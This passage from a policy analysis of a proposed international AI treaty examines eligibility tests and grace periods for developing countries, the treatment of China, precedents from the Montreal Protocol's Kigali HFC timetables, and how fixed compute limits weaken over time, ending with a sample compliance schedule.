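- In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati technology company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Permission to buy is not delivery, and other firms also run chips in the country.
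- Singapore's government said in 2024 that its data centres had more than 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, most of it for ordinary computing. With cooling and networking, an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts. If just 1 per cent of the capacity ran H100s, Singapore would have 10,000 of them.

India's national pool and the Emirati licence are close in number of chips, although the GB300 is much faster than most of the chips in India's pool. India's pool comes to 26 chips per million people, while the Emirati licence comes to about 3,200.

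Suppose an agreement used these four tests. A country would qualify for extra time if it had

- an income below the World Bank's high-income line, which stood at $13,845 a head in 2023
- fewer than 100 advanced chips per million people
- fewer than 10,000 advanced chips in total
- no developer that had trained a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and no site with more than 10,000 chips

The last three limits are invented for the example.

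| Country | Income | Chips per head | Total chips | Frontier activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Qualifies | Almost certainly qualifies | Almost certainly qualifies | Qualifies |
| Bangladesh | Qualifies | Almost certainly qualifies | Almost certainly qualifies | Qualifies |
| Brazil | Qualifies | Depends on the count | Depends on the count | Probably qualifies |
| India | Qualifies | Probably qualifies | Fails | Depends on how the pool is counted |
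| Singapore | Fails | Probably fails | Probably fails | Depends on foreign companies |
| United Arab Emirates | Fails | Fails once the chips arrive | Fails once the chips arrive | Fails |

The income test is the easiest to apply, because the World Bank already publishes the figures. It is also a reasonable guide to whether a government can afford inspectors and regulators. But it would give India and Bangladesh the same delay because their incomes per head are similar, even though India has an advanced software industry and tens of thousands of AI chips.

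The per-head test repeats the ozone result. At 100 chips per million people, India could have 146,000 chips and Singapore about 600. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second, India's chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about two hours, while Singapore's would take 19 days. The test would disqualify Singapore for owning a number of chips that India could install in one building while staying far below its limit.

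Counting total chips corrects this, and it tracks the danger more closely than the other two numerical tests. It would also count against India, where the chips serve 1.46 billion people, and Indian negotiators would call that a penalty for being large. Their objection would be reasonable if the test determined all of a country's obligations. The test would be easier to defend if it determined only how soon a country had to register its chips, since a country with 38,000 of them in a national programme already has officials who know where they are.

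The activity test has trouble with borders. In 2023 a government-backed institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters (learned numbers) trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 1.8 × 10¹¹ × 3.5 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴

The model exceeds the example's limit nearly four times over. But the institute trained it on chips rented from Amazon, so a test that counted only machines inside the Emirates could have missed it. The reverse could happen in Brazil. If an American company built a large site there to serve customers abroad, Brazil could lose its extra time because of chips that no Brazilian controlled. The drafters could address both cases by counting a training run against the developer's home state as well as the state with the chips, and by making the company that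 owns a large site pay for registering it.

### Combining income with computing power

Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol gave a country one status that determined all of its treatment under the treaty, apart from later compromises over money. For AI, it would make more sense to decide eligibility separately for each duty, because the reasons for delay differ. Countries need extra time to adopt product rules and set up incident offices because they lack officials and money, and income measures that shortage fairly well. Extra time to register chips is safe only in countries with few chips, and income does not measure how many chips a country has.

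Under such an arrangement, Kenya and Bangladesh would get all the delays. India would have extra time for product rules and its incident office but would have to register its chips at once. Brazil's treatment would depend on a count. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates would get no delays because both are rich enough to comply, though their diplomats would object that Article 5 had treated richer countries more generously.

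Far fewer countries would qualify if eligibility depended on the UN's list of least developed countries instead of income. Kenya, Brazil and India are not on the list, and Bangladesh would qualify only until it left. An outside body already maintains the list, so the parties to an AI agreement would not have to judge one another's eligibility. But using it would exclude many poor countries that lack regulators.

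Who writes the eligibility rules will matter as much as which thresholds they choose. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, from the UN's trade and development agency (UNCTAD), found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, had joined none of seven major international AI initiatives. If the members of those initiatives drew up the list of qualifying countries, most of the countries that might qualify would have had no part in it. By contrast, the parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone drew up their list at a meeting that developing countries attended.

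### Triggers and how to stay just below them

With an automatic trigger, a country graduates when a published figure passes a threshold, so no government has to accuse another of no longer qualifying. The OECD uses an automatic trigger for its list of aid recipients. According to the Finnish official in the 2023 emails, the list is reviewed every three years, and a country drops off if its income has stayed above a threshold for three years. The waiting period keeps a country from losing its status because of a single year of high oil prices.

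Any trigger gives governments a reason to stop just short of it. If a country loses its grace period at 10,000 chips, it could hold at 9,900 and replace them with chips four times as fast, which would equal 39,600 of the old ones. The agreement should therefore count operations per second. A government could also arrange for a large delivery the day after the annual count. Using the highest monthly figure of the year would prevent this. If a government rented computing power in a neighbouring country, its own total would not include it, so the agreement would need reports from the companies that rent out the chips.

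The more abruptly countries lose their benefits at the threshold, the more tempted they are to stay below it. Suppose the delay and accompanying aid are worth $20 million a year to a country, and every thousand extra chips would bring in $2 million a year. A country at the threshold would lose money by expanding unless it added more than 10,000 chips at once. Most would not expand, which would hold back their hospitals and universities without improving safety. If the benefits instead shrank by $1 million for each thousand chips over the threshold, expanding would always be profitable, and the country would lose its special treatment gradually over the next 20,000 chips.

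Gradual loss of eligibility suits funding and product rules, but it is too slow for large clusters. According to Finke, the fastest planned gigawatt data centre would take about a year to build, so a review held every three years could come two years after the site began operating. For duties that concern chips, the trigger should be the chip order or the building permit, because a company that wants to install 50,000 chips has to buy them and arrange electricity long before it can switch them on, and both steps leave records.

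The agreement also has to say whether a country can qualify again after it graduates. The ozone treaty let countries qualify by cutting their use, so states that had already begun to comply gained the right to stop. For chip registration, graduation should be permanent, since a government that has learned to keep a register loses nothing by keeping it. Graduation based on income should be reversible, because a country hit by a war or an earthquake may lose the officials it relied on, and its regulators would need some extra time again.

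## Deciding how to treat China

China would qualify for extra time under an income test but not under a test based on frontier activity. Its income per head was about $13,400 in 2023, a few hundred dollars below the World Bank's high-income line, yet Finke treats it as the closest rival to the United States in building frontier models. A limit that exempted China would let one of the two leading states continue frontier development, so negotiators have to decide how to treat it before they can settle much else.

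### China's status under other treaties

China has a reasonable case for calling itself a developing country. In 2020 Premier Li Keqiang said that some 600 million Chinese people lived on about 1,000 yuan a month, then around $140. Income per person is roughly a sixth of that in the United States. But the effects on other countries depend on China's total output, and China emits about a third of the world's carbon dioxide.

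China has been an Article 5 party to the ozone treaty since it joined, and it has received more from the Multilateral Fund than any other country. In 1999 the Fund agreed to pay it $150 million to close its CFC factories. China ended production in 2007, before the 2010 deadline, though scientists later traced new emissions of one CFC to its eastern provinces. It is now the world's largest producer of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), and its Article 5 status still gives it extra time to cut them. Most rich countries made their first 10 per cent cut in 2019, while China only had to freeze its use in 2024 and makes the same cut in 2029.

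China is not listed in Annex I of the climate convention, so it never had a Kyoto target, and under the Paris Agreement it sets its own pledge. In September 2025 Xi Jinping promised for the first time to cut China's total emissions, by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035. China made this promise without giving up its developing-country status.

When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it accepted a limit on trade-distorting farm subsidies of 8.5 per cent of production, between the 5 per cent generally allowed to rich members and the 10 per cent generally allowed to developing members. On 23 September 2025 Premier Li Qiang said that China would not seek new special and differential treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. Chinese officials stressed that China remained a developing country, and the announcement did not affect the benefits it already had.

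In both climate and trade, China has accepted heavier obligations one at a time while keeping its developing-country label. An AI agreement could take the same approach.

### The American objection

American politicians object to calling China a developing country. In September 2022 the Senate approved the HFC amendment to the ozone treaty by 69 votes to 27. Before that vote, senators agreed by 96 to 0 to attach a declaration that China is not a developing country and to instruct the Secretary of State to seek China's removal from Article 5. The United States proposed reclassifying China in 2023, but the other parties did not adopt the proposal.

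In March 2023 the House of Representatives voted 415 to 0 for a bill that would have required the State Department to work against China's developing-country status in international organisations. The Senate's foreign relations committee backed a similar bill a few months later. Neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

An AI treaty that gave China extra time as a developing country would need the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, and the Senate recently declared, with no votes against, that China isn't one. A president could try to avoid the Senate with an executive agreement, but Congress could still refuse to fund inspectors. An American negotiator therefore has little room to accept even a short developing-country delay for China.

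### What China asks for on AI

Chinese diplomacy on AI is mostly about access and influence. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which claims an equal right for all countries to develop and use AI and opposes exclusive groups that hold others back. A Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025, with proposals on shared infrastructure, open-source models and help for developing countries. Both also deal with safety, and according to the World Internet Conference, China's policy documents include measures against losing control of AI.

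China pursues the same themes at the UN, where it sponsored a 2024 General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building. It often negotiates jointly with the Group of 77 (G77), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. In June 2025, while the UN was drafting rules for its scientific panel and dialogue on AI, the G77 and China declined to support the text. They were asking for help with regulation rather than exemption from it. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reports that they wanted the new bodies to prioritize helping developing countries write their own AI policies and laws.

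China's largest project is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more soon joined. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the 37, among them Russia, Pakistan, Kenya, South Africa, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia. The last three are also among the five states that became subject to new American chip licence rules in November. No G7 or EU country signed in Shanghai, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*.

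China ratified the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on 6 November (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three ratifications are enough to bring it into force. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the effective date of both the agreement and the Russian decree accepting it, so the date may apply only to the decree.

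Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, describes the agreement's main articles. The agreement covers only civilian AI, and any state may apply to join. Its functions include matching suppliers of technology with countries that need it, building capacity, and aligning national strategies and technical standards. The Council decides by consensus or, failing that, by two-thirds of the members present and voting, and Magliveras mentions no veto for China. Among the articles he describes, only the one on finance treats rich and poor countries differently. Dues follow the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, which has a separate class for the least developed countries, and the Council may also consider a member's level of development and capacity to pay. None of the articles he describes limits how powerful a model may be.

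After ratification, China's foreign ministry said the World AI Cooperation Organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, according to 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

### Whether China has asked for a delay

None of these documents contains a request for a later start to limits on frontier models. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because no government has proposed such limits to China, so there has been nothing to postpone.

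Other countries have come closer than China to arguing for grace periods. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Mongolia's former president, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, said that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning", and that nations first had to be able to seize the opportunities. Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, reports his remark alongside China's offer of training and infrastructure. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian diplomat called for fair and affordable access to computing power and models for all countries (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). Enkhbayar's case for waiting applies to countries that have barely started with AI, so it doesn't cover China.

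Chinese experts have leaned towards firm rules for the most dangerous systems. Li Yan (2026), who directs an institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, recommends scientifically defined risk thresholds and safety "red lines" in the journal *Global AI Innovative Governance*. The World Internet Conference proposes holding leading developers responsible for frontier risks, which would put China alongside the United States. Staff of Alibaba Cloud and Tencent contributed to its report. Neither publication commits the Chinese government, but both would make it awkward for Beijing to claim that Chinese laboratories need more time.

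China also has no shortage of officials, which is the usual justification for delaying the less demanding duties. It already has rules on generative AI services and on labelling AI-generated content. It could set up an incident office or a chip register as quickly as most rich countries.

China's main grievance is American export controls on chips. Xi told the Shanghai conference that countries should not overstretch the concept of national security, which The Business Times reads as a rebuke of American policy. The World Internet Conference argues that such controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and may erode the advantage of the countries that impose them. In negotiations, China is therefore more likely to ask for access to chips than for a grace period, though it might also ask for a grace period so that it can give it up in exchange for something else.

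### What a seven-month gap makes of a delay

Finke assumes, citing a 2026 estimate, that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, ten years of extra time, as in the ozone treaty, would be far too long, and even one year would exceed the gap.

Let g be the gap in months and D the length of the delay. Let p be the pace of Chinese progress during the delay, as a fraction of its pace before. If American developers stop on the first day, China's lead over them when the delay ends is

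p × D − g

A negative result means China is still behind. Chinese developers catch up after seven months at full pace (p = 1) and after 14 months at half pace.

| Delay | China keeps its full pace | China progresses at half pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 month behind | 4 months behind |
| 12 months | 5 months ahead | 1 month behind |
| 24 months | 17 months ahead | 5 months ahead |

The slower case is plausible because a country that is behind can copy methods the leader has already shown to work, and would lose that help once it caught up. Shortages of advanced chips would also slow it down. But investors and engineers without projects in California might put their effort into the only place still building. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because outsiders can test only the models they have access to, and laboratories on both sides may have better ones they have not released.

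The formula also assumes that the limit stops American progress. Finke points out that a cap on training compute would not, since developers would keep improving their data and algorithms. American models would still get better during China's delay, so the table would overstate China's lead. The overstatement would be larger if progress comes mainly from better methods rather than larger runs.

Even so, a two-year delay would probably put China ahead of the United States, and it would also make China less likely to comply with the limit. When the delay ended, China would have to stop while it was ahead, with less reason to do so than ever before. In Finke's scenario, neither side has the technical means to shut down the other's data centres, and concern for reputation is the main reason to comply. American developers would have idled for two years, and would need months to build new data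 centres if China broke its promise.

Washington would refuse a delay on those terms, and probably a one-year delay too. Beijing has a similar objection to both countries stopping on the same day, because a limit that froze capabilities would keep China seven months behind for as long as the treaty lasted.

### A common ceiling instead of a common date

Negotiators could avoid both outcomes by setting a shared ceiling at the level of the best American model on the day the treaty took effect. American developers would have to stop advancing at once, while Chinese developers could continue until they reached the ceiling, which would take about seven months at their previous pace. This would let China catch up, as a short delay would, without letting it go further.

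A compute cap set at the size of the largest American run would work this way without mentioning China. Under a much lower cap, such as the one in the Scher draft, the deal's fairness would again depend on what happened to existing models trained above the cap.

The United States would still have to give up its lead, which many in Washington regard as its main protection against Chinese military AI. It would want inspectors in Chinese data centres before it stopped, since an undetected run above the ceiling would give China the lead. Finke thinks the size of the gap also affects what the leader will accept. A state with a large lead can accept conditions for relaxing the limit that track the real danger but are harder to verify. As the gap shrinks, the United States would probably insist on conditions that anyone can check.

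Chips might be a better concession to China than time, but they have the same drawback. The draft by Scher and colleagues presumes approval for chip sales between members, so Washington would have to sell China chips that it now withholds, and China would keep them if the treaty collapsed. Exporting states could reduce that risk by releasing chips in batches, each after a successful round of inspections, and only to sites that already had monitoring equipment. China would dislike the conditions, but it would gain chips, which a delay on paper cannot supply, and American companies would gain a large market.

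Both countries would also need some time to prepare. If every party got the same period, like the 120 days for registering chips in the Scher draft, the parties would not have to decide which countries count as developing. But this period should not delay the ban on starting very large training runs.

### A category for frontier developers

An agreement could use the frontier-activity test alone, regardless of income, to decide which states have the heaviest duties, such as hosting permanent inspectors and getting approval for large training runs. The United States and China would have these duties from the first day, and India would take them on if it reached the threshold.

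The parties to the ozone treaty did something similar when they added HFCs in 2016. They split the developing countries into two groups. The larger group, which included China, had to freeze its HFC use in 2024, four years before the group that included India, Pakistan and several Gulf states. China accepted the earlier date and kept its status as a developing country under the treaty.

China would gain recognition as a leading power without being classified as rich. The United States would see its main rival take on the same duties as its own, and could use this to answer critics at home who say that treaties favour China. Washington would refuse any version that let a state leave the category because of its income.

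China's difficulty would be with other developing countries. WAICO's appeal depends on China speaking for states that fear exclusion, and Pakistan, one of its founding members, has objected to a handful of capitals setting the pace. If membership of the class also brought power, like the two countries' Executive Council seats in the Scher draft, China would be joining the kind of arrangement its partners distrust. Drafters can prevent this by giving the class extra duties but no extra votes. However, the two countries with the most to give up will want some control over the rules, and both might refuse to sign a treaty that denied them it.

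### Full duties with the old status untouched

China could also accept every frontier duty from the first day without the agreement specifying whether it is a developing country. One sentence providing that nothing in the agreement affects a party's status under any other agreement would be enough. Li Qiang's 2025 announcement on trade is a close precedent, since he gave up future benefits for China but not its developing-country status.

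If China accepted these duties without a grace period, it would lose only a delay that it has not requested. It would keep its place in the ozone and climate treaties, its existing trade benefits and its standing with the G77. It would refuse a text that described this as graduation from developing-country status, because the United States could then cite that text at the next ozone meeting. For the same reason, Beijing would want the treaty to base China's duties on the size of its training runs and not mention its economy.

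The United States would get the same limits as China, starting on the same date. Some members of Congress would complain that the treaty did not change China's status as a developing country, and the unanimous votes of 2022 and 2023 suggest the complaint would be popular. The administration could reply that the treaty gives China nothing for that status, and that Congress remains free to contest ozone funding separately. A senator who cares mainly about competition in AI might accept this. One who objects to the label on principle would not, and 34 such senators could block the treaty if all 100 voted.

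The sentence on status also works well with the separate category. The category would determine who has the frontier duties, and the sentence would reassure China that being in the category had no consequences elsewhere.

This treatment would make it much easier for Washington to grant Kenya or Bangladesh several years to register small clusters and write product rules, because the same clause could never cover a laboratory in Beijing. But in the ozone talks, the poorest countries benefited from negotiating alongside China and India, whose size persuaded rich states to pay. If China had already settled its own terms with Washington, it would have less reason to hold out for terms that help poorer countries. The G77 would therefore do well to seek its fund and supply guarantees in the same package as the deal between the United States and China.

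## Setting the length and steps of the delay

An agreement that gave Kenya or Bangladesh extra time would also have to set when that time ends and whether the duties then take effect all at once or in steps. The ozone treaty gave every developing country the same dates for phasing out CFCs. For hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), it has two schedules for developing countries, so the effect of the slower one can be calculated.

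In October 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut HFCs, coolants that manufacturers had adopted as substitutes for CFCs. Use of HFCs was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. They barely affect ozone, but many trap hundreds or thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide, so the parties count them by warming effect, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

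### The Kigali timetables

*Primer on HFCs* (Zaelke, Borgford-Parnell and colleagues, 2018) sets out the timetables side by side. The percentages below show how much a country may still produce or consume, as a share of its baseline.

| Step | Most developed countries | Most developing countries | Ten slower developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline years | 2011–13 | 2020–22 | 2024–26 |
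| Freeze at baseline | no such step | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut | 90% from 2019 | 90% from 2029 | 90% from 2032 |
| Second cut | 60% from 2024 | 70% from 2035 | 80% from 2037 |
| Third cut | 30% from 2029 | 50% from 2040 | 70% from 2042 |
| Fourth cut | 20% from 2034 | no such step | no such step |
| Final level | 15% from 2036 | 20% from 2045 | 15% from 2047 |

Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan have a fourth timetable. They started a year after the other developed countries, with a smaller first cut, and will catch up with them in 2029.

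The ten countries with later dates are India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the six Gulf monarchies (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates). The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVIII/2* lists them. A draft of the Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) attributes the later dates to heat. Some substitutes for HFCs work less well in very hot weather, and the parties expected engineers to need longer to develop acceptable ones.

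Heat explains only part of the list. Under the 2016 decision, a country counts as hot if, over ten years, it averaged at least two months a year with a peak monthly average temperature above 35°C. The decision names 34 such countries, not including India. Twenty-five of the 34 got the earlier dates, including Chad, Mali and Niger, which are among the poorest countries in the world, while Qatar, one of the richest, got the later ones.

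The dates that governments asked for explain more. The Ozone Secretariat's *Updated consolidation of the amendment proposals submitted by parties* (2016) lists the freeze dates that each side was seeking as of that July. The African Group, to which 22 of the 34 hot countries belong, wanted developing countries to freeze their use in 2021, as did the European Union and most of Latin America. China and Pakistan wanted 2025 or 2026, the Gulf monarchies 2028, Iran 2029 and India 2031. The year before, according to Zaelke and colleagues, India had proposed a 15-year grace period. The Gulf monarchies got the date they had asked for, India got a date three years earlier than it wanted, and Pakistan got one at least two years later.

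India also had a strong argument that was unrelated to the 35°C test and doesn't apply to Kuwait. A country where most households have yet to buy an air conditioner loses more from an early freeze than one where households already own several. The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026) reports that air conditioners can account for a third of India's electricity use on hot summer nights, and that demand for cooling should more than double by 2035.

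### What the slower timetable costs

One way to price the split is to add up what each group may use in the 20 years from 2028, when the slower countries freeze, to 2047, when they reach their final level. The unit is the baseline-year, meaning one year's use at the baseline level. For most developing countries, the sum is

(1 × 1.0) + (6 × 0.9) + (5 × 0.7) + (5 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.2) = 13.0

and for the ten slower countries it is

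(4 × 1.0) + (5 × 0.9) + (5 × 0.8) + (5 × 0.7) + (1 × 0.15) = 16.15

The slower countries may use about 24 per cent more. Most developed countries may use 4.3 baseline-years over the same period, about a third of what most developing countries get.

The slower countries end at a lower level, 15 per cent of the baseline instead of 20. But that reduces their use by only 0.05 baseline-years each year, so they would need another 63 years, until 2110, to make up for the extra 3.15 baseline-years they used.

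The later baseline adds to the difference. In the text UNEP publishes, a developing country's baseline is its average HFC use in the baseline years plus 65 per cent of its baseline for HCFCs, older coolants that the treaty was already phasing out. Suppose a country used 100 units of HFCs a year in 2020–22, the HCFC part adds 50, and its HFC use grows by 10 per cent a year. With the earlier dates, its baseline is 150. Four years later its HFC use is 146, so with the later dates its baseline is 196. Its total allowance from 2028 to 2047 is 1,950 units on the faster timetable and about 3,170 on the slower one, 63 per cent more, even if it does not deliberately inflate its baseline.

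This concession still did little harm to the climate as a whole. India is by far the largest of the three slower countries whose HFC use the treaty's expert panel reported in 2024, and its highest listed annual figure was 57 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Multiplying that by 3.15 gives 180 million tonnes of extra use. The Ozone Secretariat projects that the Kigali agreement will prevent more than 80 billion tonnes of emissions by 2050. India's real baseline will be higher, but even if it were three times as high, the extra use would be less than 1 per cent of that saving.

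The generous dates did not get the ten countries to ratify quickly, either. By April 2024, more than seven years after the deal, only India and the United Arab Emirates had ratified it. Iran, Iraq and Qatar still had not done so by early October 2026.

### Exemptions, reviews and early steps

The 34 hot countries have a second form of relief, much narrower than a later date, which exempts three types of air conditioner, all of them systems with ducts or several indoor units. A country that wants the exemption has to tell the Ozone Secretariat at least a year before its freeze date. The exemption lasts four years and can be renewed. The country has to report the exempted gases separately, and the Multilateral Fund will not pay to replace them while the exemption lasts. Chad, which has the earlier dates, can keep using HFCs in the machines that are hardest to convert while it cuts them elsewhere.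 Losing the funding also gives a government a reason not to claim the exemption for machines it could convert.

In an AI agreement, exempting a particular activity would often make a longer delay unnecessary. If a state's only difficulty were registering its universities' small chip clusters, the parties could exempt those clusters for four years and apply every other duty on time.

The parties also planned to check whether the reasons for the slower dates would still apply. They asked their expert panel to review HFC substitutes in 2022 and every five years afterwards. They also asked for a special review, four or five years before 2028, to consider giving the ten slower countries two more years if their use of cooling equipment grew beyond a threshold that the parties did not specify.

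The *2024 Progress Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (Carvalho, Maranion and Walter-Terrinoni, 2024) contains the special review. On most of the criteria, including price and commercial availability, the panel found no difference between the ten countries and other developing countries. The one exception was whether local industry and consumers accepted the substitutes as technically proven. The panel left any change of dates to the parties. That autumn, in *Decision XXXVI/10* (Ozone Secretariat), the parties asked for an updated report in 2026 but did not grant the two extra years.

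By 2024 the technical case for treating the ten countries differently had largely disappeared, but their dates stayed the same. The special review could only have led to later dates, because the parties had asked the panel to consider a deferral, not an earlier freeze. The parties could still have voted to tighten the schedule, but no one had a standing duty to propose it. An AI agreement should instruct its reviewers to recommend shorter delays as well as longer ones.

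Steps before the final deadline are useful because they reveal problems early. The freeze for most developing countries came 21 years before their final level is due. In December 2025 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, counted 14 countries, out of 122 with data, whose latest reported HFC use was above their baseline (EIA 2025). The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) says that almost all parties have met their first targets. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since some of the EIA's figures were for 2023, before the freeze applied, and the secretariat's earlier draft attributes a few cases to errors in the original baseline data. The parties have two decades to help the countries that are struggling, whereas with a single deadline in 2045 and no freeze, they might have learned of the problem only then.

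The ozone timetables have steps five or six years apart partly because cooling equipment lasts a long time. An air conditioner sold in Delhi in 2028 may still need its original refrigerant in the late 2030s. AI chips last only a few years, so an AI agreement has much less reason for such long gaps. Better training methods also weaken a compute limit every year, which is a reason for shorter gaps.

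### How quickly a fixed limit weakens

If the compute needed for a model of given ability falls by a factor r each year, then after t years a training run at a fixed limit produces a model that would have taken

rᵗ × the limit

on the day the treaty began. With r equal to 3, a run at the limit is 9 times as effective after two years and 243 times as effective after five. The table compares three rates.

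| Length of the treaty | 1.8-fold a year | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.8 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 years | 3.2 | 9 | 36 |
| 5 years | 19 | 243 | 7,776 |
| 10 years | 357 | 59,049 | 60,466,176 |

Nobody knows well how fast the compute needed for a given level of AI performance is falling. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given score on standard tests of language models had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a fall of about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI had found slower progress in image recognition, about 1.7-fold a year. A sixfold annual fall is slightly faster than the fast end of Epoch's range.

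These estimates also concern predicting text and labelling pictures, whereas a government would worry about AI breaking into networks or designing pathogens. They leave out what developers do after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use software tools, so the real rate may be higher. A treaty with a strict limit could lower the rate, because researchers discover better methods partly by running large experiments and would be able to run fewer. AI systems that help with the research could raise it.

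Small errors in the rate compound, and after ten years the slowest and fastest columns of the table are 170,000-fold apart. The ten-year figures illustrate this compounding and shouldn't be taken as forecasts. At sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take so few after a decade that one modern chip could train it in under three minutes, which is very hard to believe. Progress would surely slow long before then. But a drafter can reject a ten-year delay without the ten-year figures, because even at the slowest rate the limit would have weakened 19-fold after five years.

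### What this means for the length of a delay

The training limit would bind every state from the first day, so the weakening affects poorer states' extra time indirectly, through the chip register.

If the parties leave the limit at 10²⁶ operations, breaking it in a year will still take about 3,200 chips, and a poor state can safely wait to register a few hundred. But everybody may then lawfully train more capable models every year. If the parties instead lower the limit to hold capability steady, the number of chips needed to break it falls too. With a threefold cut each year, the number is about 1,070 after one year, 360 after two and 13 after five. A long delay in registering small clusters is therefore compatible only with a limit that allows more capable models each year.

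If the limit does fall, the safe length of the delay is the time until a cluster of the exempted size could break it. Let n be the number of chips needed at the start and m the largest cluster that may stay unregistered. The delay is safe for

t = ln(n ÷ m) ÷ ln(r)

years. With n at 3,200 and m at 100 chips, that is nearly six years if the compute needed falls 1.8-fold a year, just over three years at threefold, and just under two at sixfold. A cautious drafter would choose two. Letting clusters of 300 chips wait would shorten the safe period to about 16 months at the sixfold rate.

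For duties to hire incident staff or write rules for AI products, the length of the delay should instead depend on how fast a government can train people. The five years that governments had to build up disease surveillance are a better guide to those duties than evidence about chips.

### Dates and triggers

With a calendar date, a government knows in advance when it must be ready, so a ministry can ask for money in the right year's budget and enrol trainees in time. But the date does not change in response to events. If a laboratory found a way to train dangerous models with a hundredth of the compute, a delay with three years left would still last three years.

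The alternative is to end the delay with a trigger, as with graduation. A capability test is the trigger most closely tied to the danger. The parties could agree, for example, that poorer states' extra time ends once any model breaks into well-defended networks without human help in a standard test. But a model has to be built before it can be tested, and its developer may have had it for months by then. The developer also has some control over the result, since it decides when to submit the model and how hard to try to bring out its abilities. The test would also penalize the wrong people, since a result in California would end the extra time in Nairobi even though the ministry there would be no closer to having trained staff.

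A data centre above a set size is easier to observe, and it is in the country whose extra time is at stake. But a size threshold misses models trained with few chips or, like Falcon 180B, on machines rented abroad. Developers can also stay below it by dividing one large site into several smaller ones.

A yearly review by the parties could take account of everything, including unforeseen events. But it would be too slow for data centres, given the four-month build that Finke reports. If construction started the day after a review, the site could run for eight months before the next one. In that time even 10,000 chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the limit in the example. A yearly review would come in time only for gigawatt sites, which take 12 months to build.

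A trigger also needs a notice period, and the time it takes to build a data centre limits how long it can be. Suppose a chip maker must report a large order within 30 days, and the duty to register begins 90 days after the report. The duty could then start as late as four months after the order, the same month the fastest builder could switch the site on. With a longer notice period, the site could be running before the duty began.

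Triggers and fixed dates suit different duties. A government can forbid a training run or order a company to register its chips within weeks, so a trigger can bring those duties forward. Training inspectors takes longer, so duties that need trained staff should have fixed dates. If a capability test gives an alarming result, the agreement could provide money and foreign specialists to states that are still hiring, without changing their deadlines.

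For duties that have triggers, the parties should also set a date and apply whichever comes first. Otherwise, the trigger might never be reached and the delay would have no end.

### A sample schedule

The schedule below applies these rules to a hypothetical agreement. The agreement's limit on training starts at 10²⁶ operations and falls by nearly 9 per cent a month, which cuts it to about a third each year. The schedule counts months from the day the treaty takes effect.

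| Duty | Most states | States with extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the limit on training | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| Register clusters of more than 300 chips and admit inspectors | Month 4 | Month 4 |
| Register clusters of 100 to 300 chips | Month 4 | Month 12 |
| Register clusters of 16 to 100 chips | Month 4 | Month 24 |
| Staff an office to detect AI incidents | Month 12 | Half the posts by month 24, all by month 48 |
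| Regulate high-risk AI products, such as those used in hiring and hospitals | Month 24 | Month 48 |
| Regulate other AI products | Month 36 | Month 84 |

A single trigger ends a state's extra time for registering clusters. If companies report orders to ship more than 1,000 chips to the state within a year, the extra time ends 90 days later. This threshold is close to the 1,070 chips that could break the limit after the first year. The incident office has a halfway step because, like the HFC freeze, it would show the other parties early which states need help.

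By the arithmetic above, the schedule fails at several points, the first within two weeks. A site with 100,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in 12 days, yet nobody has to register it or let inspectors in until month 4. The extra time for poorer states does not cause this gap, since most such sites are in the United States and China. To close it, the largest sites would need to register within days, as in the staged version that Scher and colleagues considered.

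The next problem arises around month 14, when the limit has fallen far enough for 900 linked chips to reach it in a year. In a state with extra time, a developer could split those chips into ten clusters of 90, which can stay unregistered until month 24. Putting the clusters in different buildings would slow them down, because the chips would exchange data more slowly than chips in the same room. The drafters could treat clusters with the same owner as one, but a developer determined to cheat would set up ten companies. A stricter rule would give extra time only to isolated clusters whose owners have no chips elsewhere.

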